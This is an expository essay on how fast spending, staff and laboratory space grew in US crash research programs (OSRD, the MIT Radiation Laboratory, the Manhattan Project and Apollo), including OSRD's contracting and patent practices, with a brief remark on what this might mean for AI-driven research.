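# Wartime crash research programs and how fast research capacity can grow

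## The four programs and what is meant by research capacity

In a crash research program, a government gives research top priority and ample money to save time, and accepts the waste that results. The United States ran several in the mid-twentieth century, and four of them left unusually full records. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised civilian science for the Second World War, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar, the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and Project Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon. These programs offer some of the best evidence on how quickly a state can greatly expand its research.

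Politicians often cite these cases in emergencies. Gross and Sampat (2022) recall in *Crisis Innovation* that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists and policymakers called for a concentrated research effort, and many named the Manhattan Project as the model. The cases are also relevant to people who study AI, because AI systems that did a large share of human researchers' work would suddenly increase research labour, possibly faster than any university system could train researchers. In each of the four programs, the government removed one limit on research, usually money, and the work then ran into others. AI-driven research might follow a similar pattern, with labour as the first limit removed.

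### The programs

OSRD grew out of a one-page proposal that Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, as France was collapsing. Bush asked for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons, and Roosevelt agreed. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) formally began on 27 June, with eight members, no other staff and money from the President's discretionary budget. It did not cover engineering development or military medicine, so on 28 June 1941 Roosevelt created OSRD above it, with responsibility for both and funds from Congress. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), which uses OSRD's contract records from the National Archives, the agency had spent over $536 million on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts by mid-1946. The results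 included radar, an influenza vaccine, support for the mass production of penicillin, and the proximity fuze, which used radio echoes to set off a shell near its target. Much of this history comes from people who ran the agency and wanted to promote their views on postwar science policy, and Gross and Sampat advise reading their accounts with caution.

The Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was OSRD's largest radar project. Radar locates ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. Most radar in 1940 used long waves and needed large aerials. Microwaves, with wavelengths of around ten centimetres, could work with an aerial small enough to fit in an aircraft and produce a beam narrow enough to aim a gun. Work began at MIT on 10 November 1940, months before the contract was finished, and the laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which adopted much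 of the Rad Lab's way of working, credits it with over 100 radar systems and with designs that led to $1.5 billion of industrial production. MIT News says the Rad Lab designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war. MIT is describing its own work, but the claim is consistent with Gross and Sampat's figure of a little over $3 billion for all American military purchases of radar by 1945.

The Manhattan Project's single goal was to build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. It began with a government committee on uranium, which first met in October 1939 and obtained $6,000 the following February. NDRC and then OSRD ran the research until the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 to build the factories. The National Park Service dates the project from 18 June 1942. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December, and OSRD handed over its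 remaining fission contracts on 1 May 1943. The first test explosion took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion.

Apollo was a Cold War program. President Kennedy set its deadline on 25 May 1961, when he announced that the United States would land an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency founded in 1958, made the first landing on 20 July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972 (NASA, *Managing the Moon Program*). The purpose was largely political. *An Assessment of the Decision* says the program was meant to show that the country would not take a back seat to the Soviet Union. This made Apollo's funding less secure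 than the Manhattan Project's. Secrecy had let that project's managers make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, whereas NASA's administrator, James Webb, spent seven years manoeuvring in Washington to keep Apollo supplied.

These four programs are not independent observations. The Rad Lab was part of OSRD, and the bomb project was also there in its early years. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised the Manhattan Project until the test. Any similarities among the three wartime efforts may be partly due to the same few people setting them up in the same country at the same time. Apollo is the only outside check, and it was not part of a war effort.

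The programs also differ in breadth, which is easy to miss when the Manhattan Project is the usual example. OSRD worked on dozens of problems at the same time, which Gross and Sampat call "many moonshots pursued all at once." A country trying to increase its research effort across all fields is more like OSRD than the Manhattan Project.

### What each program inherited

Conant held that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Once the war had come, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." All four programs drew on knowledge or equipment that others had already paid for, so any estimate of their speed depends on how much of that earlier work one counts.

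Of the four programs, radar had the most convenient starting point. Physicists understood how to transmit and receive radio echoes well before 1940, and the advantages of microwaves were well known. But when NDRC's microwave committee surveyed American work in the summer of 1940, it found no source powerful enough at the right wavelengths. British physicists had solved that problem in February with the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced kilowatts when the best American tube produced about a watt. A British mission under Henry Tizard brought one to Washington in September, and the Rad Lab opened two months later with the hardest invention already available.

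The bomb project began with a recent discovery and many open questions. Just before Christmas 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split when neutrons struck them, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, a second possible explosive, and a British committee codenamed MAUD concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in roughly two years. That report did much to persuade Bush and Roosevelt. Basic physics results were still coming in after the Army joined the project. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, one day after General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, had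 told the chemical firm DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

Apollo inherited mostly hardware and the people who knew how to build it. Wernher von Braun and about 125 other German rocket specialists had come to the United States after 1945 and developed the Redstone missile for the Army. In April 1957, months before the Soviet satellite Sputnik, his group began studying a booster that would cluster existing engines to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, twenty times Redstone's. This became the Saturn rocket. John Logsdon's chapter *Planning for a Lunar Journey* shows that NASA chose a lunar landing as its long-term goal in mid-1959, and that its decision that December to burn liquid hydrogen in Saturn's upper stages probably allowed experts to tell Kennedy in 1961 that a landing by 1967 was possible. In February 1961 a NASA committee reported that "no invention or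 breakthrough is believed to be required". Webb later maintained that Apollo was mainly a management exercise, a view that *A Meaning for Apollo* endorses. As the program's manager he had reason to say so, but the committee had said much the same about the technology before he had any record to defend. The committee's cost estimate was far less reliable. It expected just under $7 billion through fiscal 1968, and Logsdon puts the eventual cost at $24 billion.

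OSRD could draw on existing scientists and laboratories in universities and in companies such as General Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories, but the government had almost no way to pay them. Gross and Sampat note that before 1940 there was little federal money for research outside the government's own laboratories, except in agriculture. The National Institute of Health had a small budget and spent most of it in-house. Bush had one administrative model, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal aircraft-research body he had chaired, but otherwise OSRD had to invent the federal research contract as it went along.

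The length of each effort changes a good deal with the starting point:

| Effort | Earlier step | Program begins | Result | From earlier step | From program start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave radar | Cavity magnetron, February 1940 | Rad Lab opens, November 1940 | Crude set under test on an MIT roof, December 1940 | 10 months | 1 month |
| Atomic bomb | Fission, December 1938 | Army district, August 1942 | Test explosion, July 1945 | 6 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months |
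| Moon landing | Large-booster studies, April 1957 | Kennedy's speech, May 1961 | First landing, July 1969 | 12 years 3 months | 8 years 2 months |

The useful comparison is across each row. The last column doesn't rank the programs, because the radar row ends at a first trial and the other two end at a finished achievement. For example, the popular picture of a three-year atomic bomb leaves out more than half the time between the discovery of fission and the bomb, including the period when physicists established that a bomb was feasible.

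### Capacity, input and output

"More research" can mean more capacity, more input or more output, and the four programs expanded these at different rates. *Research capacity* is the people, laboratories, equipment, materials and organisation available to do research at a given time. *Research input* is the money, researcher-years, laboratory space and computing used over a period. *Research output is* the working devices, inventions, patents and solved problems that result. Capacity is a stock, while input and output are flows. A treasury can multiply funding within weeks, but everything else grows later, by a smaller factor, or not at all.

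Money may fail to increase research capacity because something researchers need doesn't exist yet. In 1940 the crucial question about the bomb was whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Physicists knew what experiment to do but couldn't do it without enriched uranium. A single mass spectrometer, the instrument then used to separate the isotopes, would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. A larger grant would have helped only after somebody had designed better separating equipment, which was itself a research problem.

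A program's research capacity can also grow through *reallocation*, the moving of existing researchers or equipment to new work. When Lee DuBridge left the physics department at Rochester to direct the Rad Lab, his move added a physicist to the radar program but didn't increase the country's supply of physicists. OSRD deliberately relied on reallocation by preferring contractors who needed the fewest new staff and facilities. Because reallocation allows a single program to grow far faster than national research capacity does, one laboratory's growth rate is weak evidence of how fast a whole country can expand its research.

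The link between capacity and output is even looser. During the war OSRD's medical committee backed both growing penicillin from mould, where Alexander Fleming had first found it, and synthesising it chemically. It enlisted nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to work on synthesis, and some of the chemists promised results within months. Mould-grown penicillin reached the troops in bulk, while the synthetic effort ended without a usable manufacturing process. But what the chemists had learned helped to produce the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s, so any assessment of their output depends on when it is made. The input is also hard to measure. Several leading firms were already paying for their own work on synthesis and signed contracts that provided no money, so OSRD's accounts understate the effort.

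Output is also hard to measure in a common unit. Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles from OSRD's work, and these totals can at least be compared with the money spent. For the bomb or the Moon landing, however, the sponsor wanted a single event. On 15 July 1945 the Manhattan Project had hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of plant but had never exploded a bomb. The natural measure of success for such programs is the date they achieve the result.

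### Measuring growth

Two numbers make the different expansions comparable. The *growth factor* is the later value of a quantity divided by the earlier one, and it means little without the time between them. If a quantity goes from Q₁ to Q₂ in time t, then

G = Q₂ / Q₁

The *doubling time* is the time the quantity takes to double at its average growth rate:

D = t × ln 2 / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. Apollo's contractors provide an example. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 36,500 contractor employees in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. The growth factor is 376,700 / 36,500, or about 10.3 in five years. The doubling time is 5 × 0.693 / 2.334, which comes to just under a year and a half.

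A doubling time describes past growth and does not forecast future growth. Nine more doublings at that pace would have made the workforce of Apollo's contractors as large as the entire 1965 population of the United States by about 1979. Because the doubling time is an average, it also doesn't show whether the growth was steady or came in one jump. A contractor's headcount doesn't separate the engineers who solved problems from the staff who built and shipped the parts.

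A tiny starting value distorts a growth factor the most. Dividing the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion by the $6,000 of February 1940 gives a growth factor of more than 360,000. But the $6,000 was one outlay, meant for graphite and uranium oxide, and the $2.2 billion is a running total that includes factories and whole towns. A usable growth factor compares the same quantity at both ends, such as annual spending or staff on a given date, and starts from a year in which the program was already doing real work.

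## How fast spending, staff and laboratory space grew

Spending on the wartime programs doubled every few months at first and then levelled off within about three years. NASA's budget and workforce started from a much larger base and doubled about every year and a half between 1960 and 1965. Scientific staff grew more slowly than wartime spending. The Rad Lab and NASA's center for human spaceflight both counted scientists and engineers separately from other staff, and at each the number of scientists and engineers doubled about every ten months over nearly five years.

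The growth rates below are measured from an early figure to the peak or the latest available figure. The final column gives each program's yearly cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

| Series | Start | Later value | Time between | Growth factor | Doubling time | Peak share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSRD, yearly spending, early growth | $6.2 million (1940–41) | $142.5 million (1942–43) | 2 years | 23 | 5.3 months | |
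| OSRD, yearly spending, to peak | $6.2 million (1940–41) | about $167 million (1945) | about 4 years | 27 | about 10 months | about 0.07% |
| Rad Lab, all staff | about 20 (Nov 1940) | 3,897 (Aug 1945) | 4 years 9 months | 195 | 7.5 months | about 0.01% (average year) |
| Rad Lab, scientists and engineers | about 20 (Nov 1940) | 1,189 (Aug 1945) | 4 years 9 months | 59 | 9.7 months | |
| Rad Lab, floor space | 10,000 sq ft (Nov 1940) | 400,000 sq ft (Aug 1945) | 4 years 9 months | 40 | 10.7 months | |
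| Manhattan Project, monthly spending | $2.0 million (Jan 1943) | $111.4 million (Aug 1944) | 1 year 7 months | 55 | 3.3 months | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project, all workers | close to zero (Aug 1942) | 125,310 (June 1944) | 1 year 10 months | no usable base | | |
| NASA, yearly budget | $500 million (1960) | $5.2 billion (1965) | 5 years | 10.4 | 18 months | about 0.8% (Apollo alone 0.4%) |
| NASA and contractors, all staff | about 46,500 (1960) | about 410,000 (1965) | 5 years | 8.8 | 19 months | |
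| NASA human spaceflight center, scientists and engineers | 35 (Oct 1958) | 1,514 (June 1963) | 4 years 8 months | 43 | 10.3 months | |

### Spending

Gross and Sampat give OSRD's money by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. It came to $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. From the first of these years to the third, the growth factor is

G = 142.5 / 6.2 ≈ 23

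and the doubling time over those 24 months is

D = 24 × 0.693 / 3.135 ≈ 5.3 months

Growth was already slowing within those two years. Spending rose 6.4-fold from the first year to the second, doubling every 4.5 months, and 3.6-fold from the second to the third, doubling every 6.5 months. Then it nearly stopped growing. OSRD spent $167 million in 1945, only 17% more than in 1942–43. Another two years at the earlier pace would have raised yearly spending to about $3.3 billion, well above the cost of the entire Manhattan Project.

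OSRD's total spending is consistent with a plateau. It had spent $536 million by mid-1946, and subtracting its spending in the first three years leaves about $348 million for the last three, or $116 million a year. That average includes the year when OSRD was winding down, so it doesn't prove that spending was flat, but it makes much further growth unlikely. The Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* gives a lower total of $450 million by the end of the war, which would make further growth even less likely.

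The Army's district for the Manhattan Project spent $2.0 million in January 1943, $23.2 million in June and $68.0 million in November. Its monthly spending peaked in August 1944. A reader copied these figures from *The New World*, an official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, into the comments under an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein (Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*).

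Single months jump around, and half-year totals give a clearer picture:

| Half-year | Spending | Growth factor from previous half-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 1943 | $61 million | |
| July–December 1943 | $284 million | 4.7 |
| January–June 1944 | $446 million | 1.6 |
| July–December 1944 | $493 million | 1.1 |
| January–June 1945 | $364 million | 0.7 |

Most of the growth therefore took place within a year. Planners had expected much less spending. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The monthly figures for those three years add up to $1.3 billion.

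NASA's expansion was slower and lasted longer. Its yearly budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. *The Program Management Concept*, from the same NASA history, reports that procurement actions rose from roughly 44,000 to almost 300,000 over those five years. NASA spent more than $2.2 billion on physical facilities over the decade, 90% of it before 1966, more than three years before the first Moon landing.

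NASA's growth rate looks modest partly because the agency was already large. Its 1960 budget was three times what OSRD spent in its biggest year, although a dollar bought less in 1960 than in 1945.

### Scientists, other staff and floor space

The Rad Lab had about 20 scientists in November 1940. In August 1945 it had 3,897 employees, including 1,189 scientists and engineers, 1,301 other men and 1,407 other women. Total staff doubled about every 7.5 months on average, and scientific staff about every 10 months. The growth rate for total staff is somewhat too high because the 1940 figure includes only scientists.

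The starting figure is also uncertain. *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*, an American Institute of Physics catalogue entry, gives a starting size of 30 physicists, which matches the laboratory's size in mid-December 1940. Starting from 30 cuts the growth factor for total staff from 195 to 130 but lengthens the doubling time only from 7.5 months to about 8. The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so over a long period an error in the starting figure affects it much less than it affects the growth factor.

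The laboratory's floor space grew forty-fold, from 10,000 square feet at MIT when it opened to more than 400,000 by August 1945. It doubled every four to five months until early 1942, when it reached 111,000 square feet, and every two years or slightly less after that. Some of the early growth came from existing space, including an old milk company's building near the campus. Later growth depended more on new construction. MIT began one temporary wooden building in April 1942 and put up another in 1943, which was ready for use early in 1944.

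Floor space per employee fell from about 500 square feet to about 100. This doesn't show that the later staff were cramped, because the laboratory had room to spare when it employed 20 people. But MIT's president, Karl Compton, protested about having to rent rooms in scattered buildings around Cambridge.

The Rad Lab's pace wasn't unusual for a new laboratory with top priority. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which began as the group that developed the proximity fuze, had fewer than 100 staff in April 1942 and over 700 within two years, a doubling time of at most eight and a half months.

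The closest match is NASA's Space Task Group, the small team that ran Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space. It grew into the Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, which designed the Apollo spacecraft. *Personnel Growth*, an appendix to a NASA history, gives half-yearly counts of the group's scientists and engineers. Their number rose from 35 in October 1958 to 1,514 in June 1963, doubling every 10.3 months on average, compared with every 9.7 months at the Rad Lab over a period of almost the same length.

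The half-yearly counts give reason to doubt that a doubling time of ten months is a natural speed limit for building a research laboratory. NASA's group grew quickly at first, then slowed, going from 266 scientists and engineers in December 1959 to 354 in June 1961, a doubling time of more than three and a half years. Kennedy announced the lunar goal just before the end of that slow period, and the number more than quadrupled over the next two years, when the money came. The ten-month figure is an average across all three periods.

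### Small starting values

When the first value is very small, the doubling time can depend heavily on the starting month. The Space Task Group's doubling time is 10.3 months if the count starts in October 1958, with 35 scientists and engineers, but 17 months if it starts two months later, with about 175. Both starting dates are valid, so giving only one of these doubling times would be misleading.

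The Manhattan Project is even more sensitive to the starting month. Up to the same peak in August 1944, its monthly spending gives three very different rates:

| Starting month | Monthly spending | Growth factor | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1942 | $24,000 | about 4,600 | 1.9 months |
| January 1943 | $2.0 million | 55 | 3.3 months |
| June 1943 | $23.2 million | 4.8 | 6.2 months |

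Growth measured from yearly totals also depends on what the first year includes. The Manhattan Engineer District's accounts show $16.1 million for 1942, and spending in 1944 was 58 times that. But $15 million of the 1942 figure was a single transfer to OSRD. Without it, the Army had spent only $1.1 million by the end of the year, and the growth factor is over 800.

Early figures also tend to be the least reliable, which can make growth factors calculated from them inaccurate. In *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976) warn of many blanks and apparent discrepancies in the agency's data for 1958 to 1961, when NASA was growing almost geometrically and its staff had little time to keep records.

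Estimates of NASA's staff growth depend on which point in 1960 they start from. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 10,000 civil servants in 1960 and 36,000 in 1966, a factor of 3.6. But NASA had over 16,000 by the end of 1960, and counting from then gives a factor of a little over two. Much of the rise during 1960 was reallocation, including the transfer of von Braun's rocket team from the Army.

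The growth rates from the middle and end of these programs are more relevant to a government that already funds a large research system, because a whole country can't grow as a new laboratory can, by drawing resources from existing work.

### Why the growth stopped

Growth slowed sharply or reversed before the end of OSRD, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, for different reasons. A plateau in spending is therefore weak evidence that research had reached a limit.

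OSRD's growth leveled off for several reasons. Handing the bomb work to the Army in 1943 removed a fast-growing program from its budget without reducing the national effort. Money was also tight, and when congressional appropriations fell short in 1942–43, OSRD had to obtain $6 million from the War and Navy Departments to avoid cutting back on radar. The only cause that directly limited research capacity was the shortage of scientists. By 1944 hardly any were uncommitted, and contractors could take on a new problem only by dropping an old one.

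The Manhattan Project stopped growing largely because it had built most of what it set out to build. Wellerstein tracks its employment month by month using graphs from a once-secret Army personnel report. Construction employment peaked in early 1944, and total employment peaked that June at 125,310 (Gosling rounds this to 130,000). After that, running the plants became the main task. Total employment peaked 13 months before the test explosion in New Mexico, and spending peaked 11 months before it.

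Apollo's budget and workforce began to shrink even earlier relative to its goal. A NASA history of the agency's engineers says NASA's budget began to decline in fiscal 1966, when the Johnson administration was trying to contain the cost of the space program. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak workforce at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centers and 10,000 in universities. It says the total had dropped by 190,000 by 1969, so NASA made the first Moon landing with a little over half its peak workforce.

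The decline could be as fast as the growth. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, reports that Apollo employment reached 300,000 and then fell to 153,000 in 18 months, about as long as NASA's combined workforce had taken to double (19 months). Albert Siepert, an official at the Kennedy Space Center, gave Congress these numbers while defending the center's reliance on contractors, so he had an interest in making the swing look dramatic. But the larger workforce figures are consistent with his account.

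Both of these programs had the most people at work well before they produced their result. This is partly because a program has to build plants and test stands before it can use them. It also means that extra hiring didn't determine the pace of the final stage. The Rad Lab is the exception. Its staff peaked in the month Japan surrendered, so we can't tell from its records where growth would have stopped if the war had gone on.

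### Researchers and everyone else

Most of the people in the largest headcounts weren't doing research. The construction camp at Hanford, in Washington State, housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had "a couple thousand people at most", under 2% of the project's peak workforce.

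The Rad Lab and Los Alamos had similar numbers of scientists, but the Manhattan Project as a whole employed 32 times as many people as the Rad Lab. Some of those people were physicists and chemists working at Chicago, Berkeley, Columbia and other research sites. Still, the figure of 125,000 workers in 22 months is mostly a measure of how fast the United States could recruit building crews and plant operators, rather than how fast research can grow.

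The Manhattan Project also had trouble keeping its workers. Wellerstein estimates from the Army's graphs that it made about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946, nearly five for every job at the peak. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month, so a crew of 1,000 had to hire 200 people every month to stay the same size. The Rad Lab employed 6,215 people over its whole life, or 1.6 for every job at its peak. A building site can function with turnover as high as Hanford's, but that would be much harder in a laboratory, where newcomers need months to learn an unfamiliar technology.

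Even inside laboratories, headcount overstates the growth in researchers. Scientists and engineers made up 78% of NASA's Space Task Group in October 1958 and 45% of the Manned Spacecraft Center in June 1963. At the Rad Lab, their share fell from nearly 100% to 31%. Some of the growth in other staff increased research capacity, because a physicist with a machinist and a draftsman gets more done than a physicist alone. But for comparisons with a larger supply of research labour, the count of scientists and engineers is better.

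NASA's contractor figures are harder to interpret. The 1965 total of about 410,000 is the sum of 376,700 contractor employees and an estimate of NASA's own staff that is slightly below the 1966 figure of 36,000. The total includes assembly-line workers as well as design engineers, and not all of them worked on the Moon landing. Van Nimmen and colleagues say the lunar program never took more than 60% of NASA's effort.

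### Shares of GDP

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP at its peak and NASA at around 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The space figures differ mainly because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending, while the Congressional Research Service counts only Apollo, which it puts at $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966.

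The NASA figures aren't fully consistent. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, $4.5 billion was about 0.6%. A share of 0.8% would be roughly $6 billion, close to the $5.9 billion that some accounts give for NASA in 1966. Appropriations, budgets and actual spending for the same year can differ by that much, so a range of 0.6% to 0.8% is safer than either figure.

The Congressional Research Service correctly puts the Manhattan Project's peak funding at 0.4% of the country's output, but it gives the wrong year for the peak, 1946. The monthly figures in the history it cites, by Hewlett and Anderson, total $939 million for 1944 and only $281 million for 1946, so the 0.4% must refer to 1944. Wellerstein estimates that the project employed about 0.2% of the labour force at its peak, so it took a larger share of the country's output than of its workers.

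Programs that cost the same share of GDP can also take very different shares of a government's budget. The Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal outlays in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2%, because the federal budget was much larger relative to the economy during the war. The Congressional Research Service estimates that, in 2008 dollars, Apollo cost $98 billion over 14 fiscal years and the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five.

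Neither source gives OSRD's spending as a share of GDP, but the Manhattan Project's figures allow a rough estimate. OSRD's $167 million in 1945 was a little under a fifth of what the Army spent on the bomb in 1944, or about 0.07% of GDP. MIT's radar contracts came to about $107 million over five years, or roughly 0.01% of GDP in an average year. OSRD supported research on dozens of problems, from malaria drugs to radar, but at its peak it spent much less than the Manhattan Project, mainly because it didn't have to pay for factories.

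## How contracts and central laboratories put money to work

OSRD had no factories and almost no laboratories of its own. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, NDRC decided to pay outside institutions for research instead of hiring scientists and building workplaces for them. Gross and Sampat call this radical for its time. Earlier plans for large-scale federal research funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy while taxpayers wanted to know what they were paying for. Contracting kept the Washington staff small, with 850 full-time paid employees at its peak. It also let laboratories that already had benches, machinists and a payroll start on a military problem as soon as they agreed to. NDRC placed more than 200 contracts in its first year.

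### From a military problem to a contract

A problem could come from the Army or Navy, an Allied government, or scientists inside OSRD. It went first to a section, a small group of civilian specialists. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs began at this level, where specialists dealt directly with officers who knew the problem in the field. The section drew up a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, and estimates of cost and time. NDRC voted on proposals every week and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision. If a request was urgent, the section could take it straight to Bush, who could authorise it on the spot.

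OSRD's medical committee instead invited laboratories to propose their own projects. More than thirty expert committees, with hundreds of medical researchers among them, gave each proposal a letter grade, and the medical committee usually funded what they recommended. When a problem needed work and nobody had applied, the medical committee's members approached suitable researchers.

Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war then being fought. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. OSRD used the ranking to allocate leading scientists and scarce materials more than money, and it put radar, fission and penicillin near the top.

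To find contractors, NDRC surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 and recorded their staff, equipment and current research. Its officials called the list "the Bible" and used it throughout the war. After Pearl Harbor they surveyed industry in a similar way, looking mainly for firms that could take a device from laboratory trials towards production and perhaps manufacture it later. Division heads then chose the contractors that seemed likely to produce good results soonest, giving less weight to cost and to spreading contracts fairly across the country.

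Under an OSRD contract, the contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date. OSRD paid for research rather than a finished device and left the method to the contractor, which Bush called "giving a man his head." This saved time because nobody had to write a specification for something that didn't exist yet. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Researchers therefore had freedom from day to day, and OSRD could drop a poor project without breaking an agreement.

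OSRD could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, which allowed work to begin. Contractors nearly always started weeks or months before they signed anything. In July 1941 a letter from Bush authorised the chemist Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), to develop an oxygen meter. By the following February Pauling had finished three-quarters of the work planned under that letter, and the $4,250 contract still hadn't arrived. Institutions had to cover the costs in the meantime, so the practice probably favoured large and well-funded ones.

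OSRD also paid overhead, meaning a contractor's spending on things like buildings and administration that doesn't belong to any one project. The allowance was 50% for universities and 100% for firms, according to Gross and Sampat's *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021). This was new in federal research and was meant to make it worthwhile for contractors to lend their best people. Firms supplied those people at cost, so without the allowance they would have lost money on everyone they lent.

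### Patents

Despite generous payment, several companies refused to sign NDRC's first contracts, which gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, later explained that the government wanted these companies' best researchers for work that was often close to the companies' own. The government could then stop the companies from using the results or license the results to a competitor.

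After long negotiations, NDRC offered a different clause, which became known as the long form because of its length. It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it for national defence. NDRC had wanted the licence to cover all government uses, but the companies refused. They had the stronger position because the government needed the knowledge they had built up over years and couldn't quickly get it elsewhere.

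NDRC kept the original patent clause, the short form, for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training. The short form covered the Rad Lab, Caltech's rocket work, Columbia University's research on submarine detection and most medical contracts. The early fission contracts used the long form, but the contractors all agreed to give up their patent rights once it was clear that the research might lead to a bomb.

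Many of the companies in the malaria program never signed a formal contract. Gross and Sampat report a historian's suggestion that the patent terms in the short form had put them off. These companies still sent in chemical compounds, on condition that the program keep commercially sensitive information confidential. Bush wanted wider disclosure than the program's leader was willing to require, and they disagreed about this throughout the war.

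### Review and delivery

Each weapons division had military liaison officers who followed projects from the start to large-scale purchase, passed information in both directions and arranged field tests. The Army and Navy often moved these officers to other posts, and OSRD never fully made up for the contacts it lost. The medical committee held meetings of its investigators, circulated progress reports and decided which projects to speed up or end.

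The weapons divisions shared less with each other. For security reasons, they passed on only what another division needed for its work. They also competed for projects that crossed their boundaries, such as radar-aimed guns, which concerned both the fire-control and radar divisions. OSRD settled one such dispute by setting up a joint group, and Bush settled another by decree.

OSRD's responsibility continued well after a research contract ended. When a device was ready for trial, its Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to make enough copies, which could mean a single radar set or thousands of rockets. Soldiers who tested equipment without expert help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began to send scientists with it. Its Office of Field Service eventually also helped the forces use finished equipment in combat zones.

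### Where the money went

A policy of choosing whoever could start soonest gave most of the money to a few institutions:

| Recipient | OSRD contracts | Share of OSRD research spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard University | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Columbia University | $27.1 million | 5.9% |
| Western Electric, the largest industrial contractor | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
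| Ten largest university contractors together | $284.0 million | 61.5% |
| Ten largest industrial contractors together | $57.8 million | 12.5% |

These figures, from Gross and Sampat, understate industry's importance. Firms earned far more from building equipment than from OSRD research. The military's radar purchases alone were worth nearly thirty times as much as MIT's contracts.

The money was even more concentrated by state. Ten states, counting the District of Columbia as one, received 93.8% of NDRC's contract money and 88.7% of the medical committee's. Massachusetts, California and New York together received almost three-quarters of the NDRC money.

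NDRC contracts were concentrated in the same ten states even without MIT and Caltech, which each ran a huge laboratory. MIT spent 94% of its money on radar, and Caltech spent 95% on rockets and guided missiles. Excluding both leaves about $267 million of contracts, of which contractors in those states held about $239 million, or 90%. The smaller projects also went mostly to places that already had strong research institutions.

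NDRC's leaders expected criticism for this but accepted it for the sake of speed. The choice was sensible in an emergency, although it did little to build research capacity in the rest of the country. It could also work only while the favoured institutions had the capacity to take on more work.

### The Radiation Laboratory's first months

The Rad Lab is the clearest example of how fast this system could move. The British mission that brought the magnetron to Washington in September 1940 also urged NDRC to concentrate on microwaves and to set up one large laboratory, staffed mainly by civilians from universities and industry, as Britain had done. NDRC's microwave committee agreed within a month. It chose MIT because a few scientists there already had experience with microwaves, MIT could attract more, and the ocean and Boston's airport were close enough for testing.

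NDRC approved the contract on 25 October. Work started on 10 November, and about 30 physicists were at the laboratory by mid-December. On 4 January 1941, ten weeks after the approval, a set on an MIT roof picked up its first radar echoes. The laboratory first flew a set on 10 March, but the Army had already asked for experimental sets for its aircraft in February.

Money could do this only because nearly everything else was available. The physicists already worked at universities and companies and could move. MIT had floor space. Bell Telephone Laboratories quickly put the magnetron into production, and other electrical companies supplied components. If the Rad Lab had needed to train its physicists or invent its own microwave source, a letter of intent would not have led to a radar echo in ten weeks.

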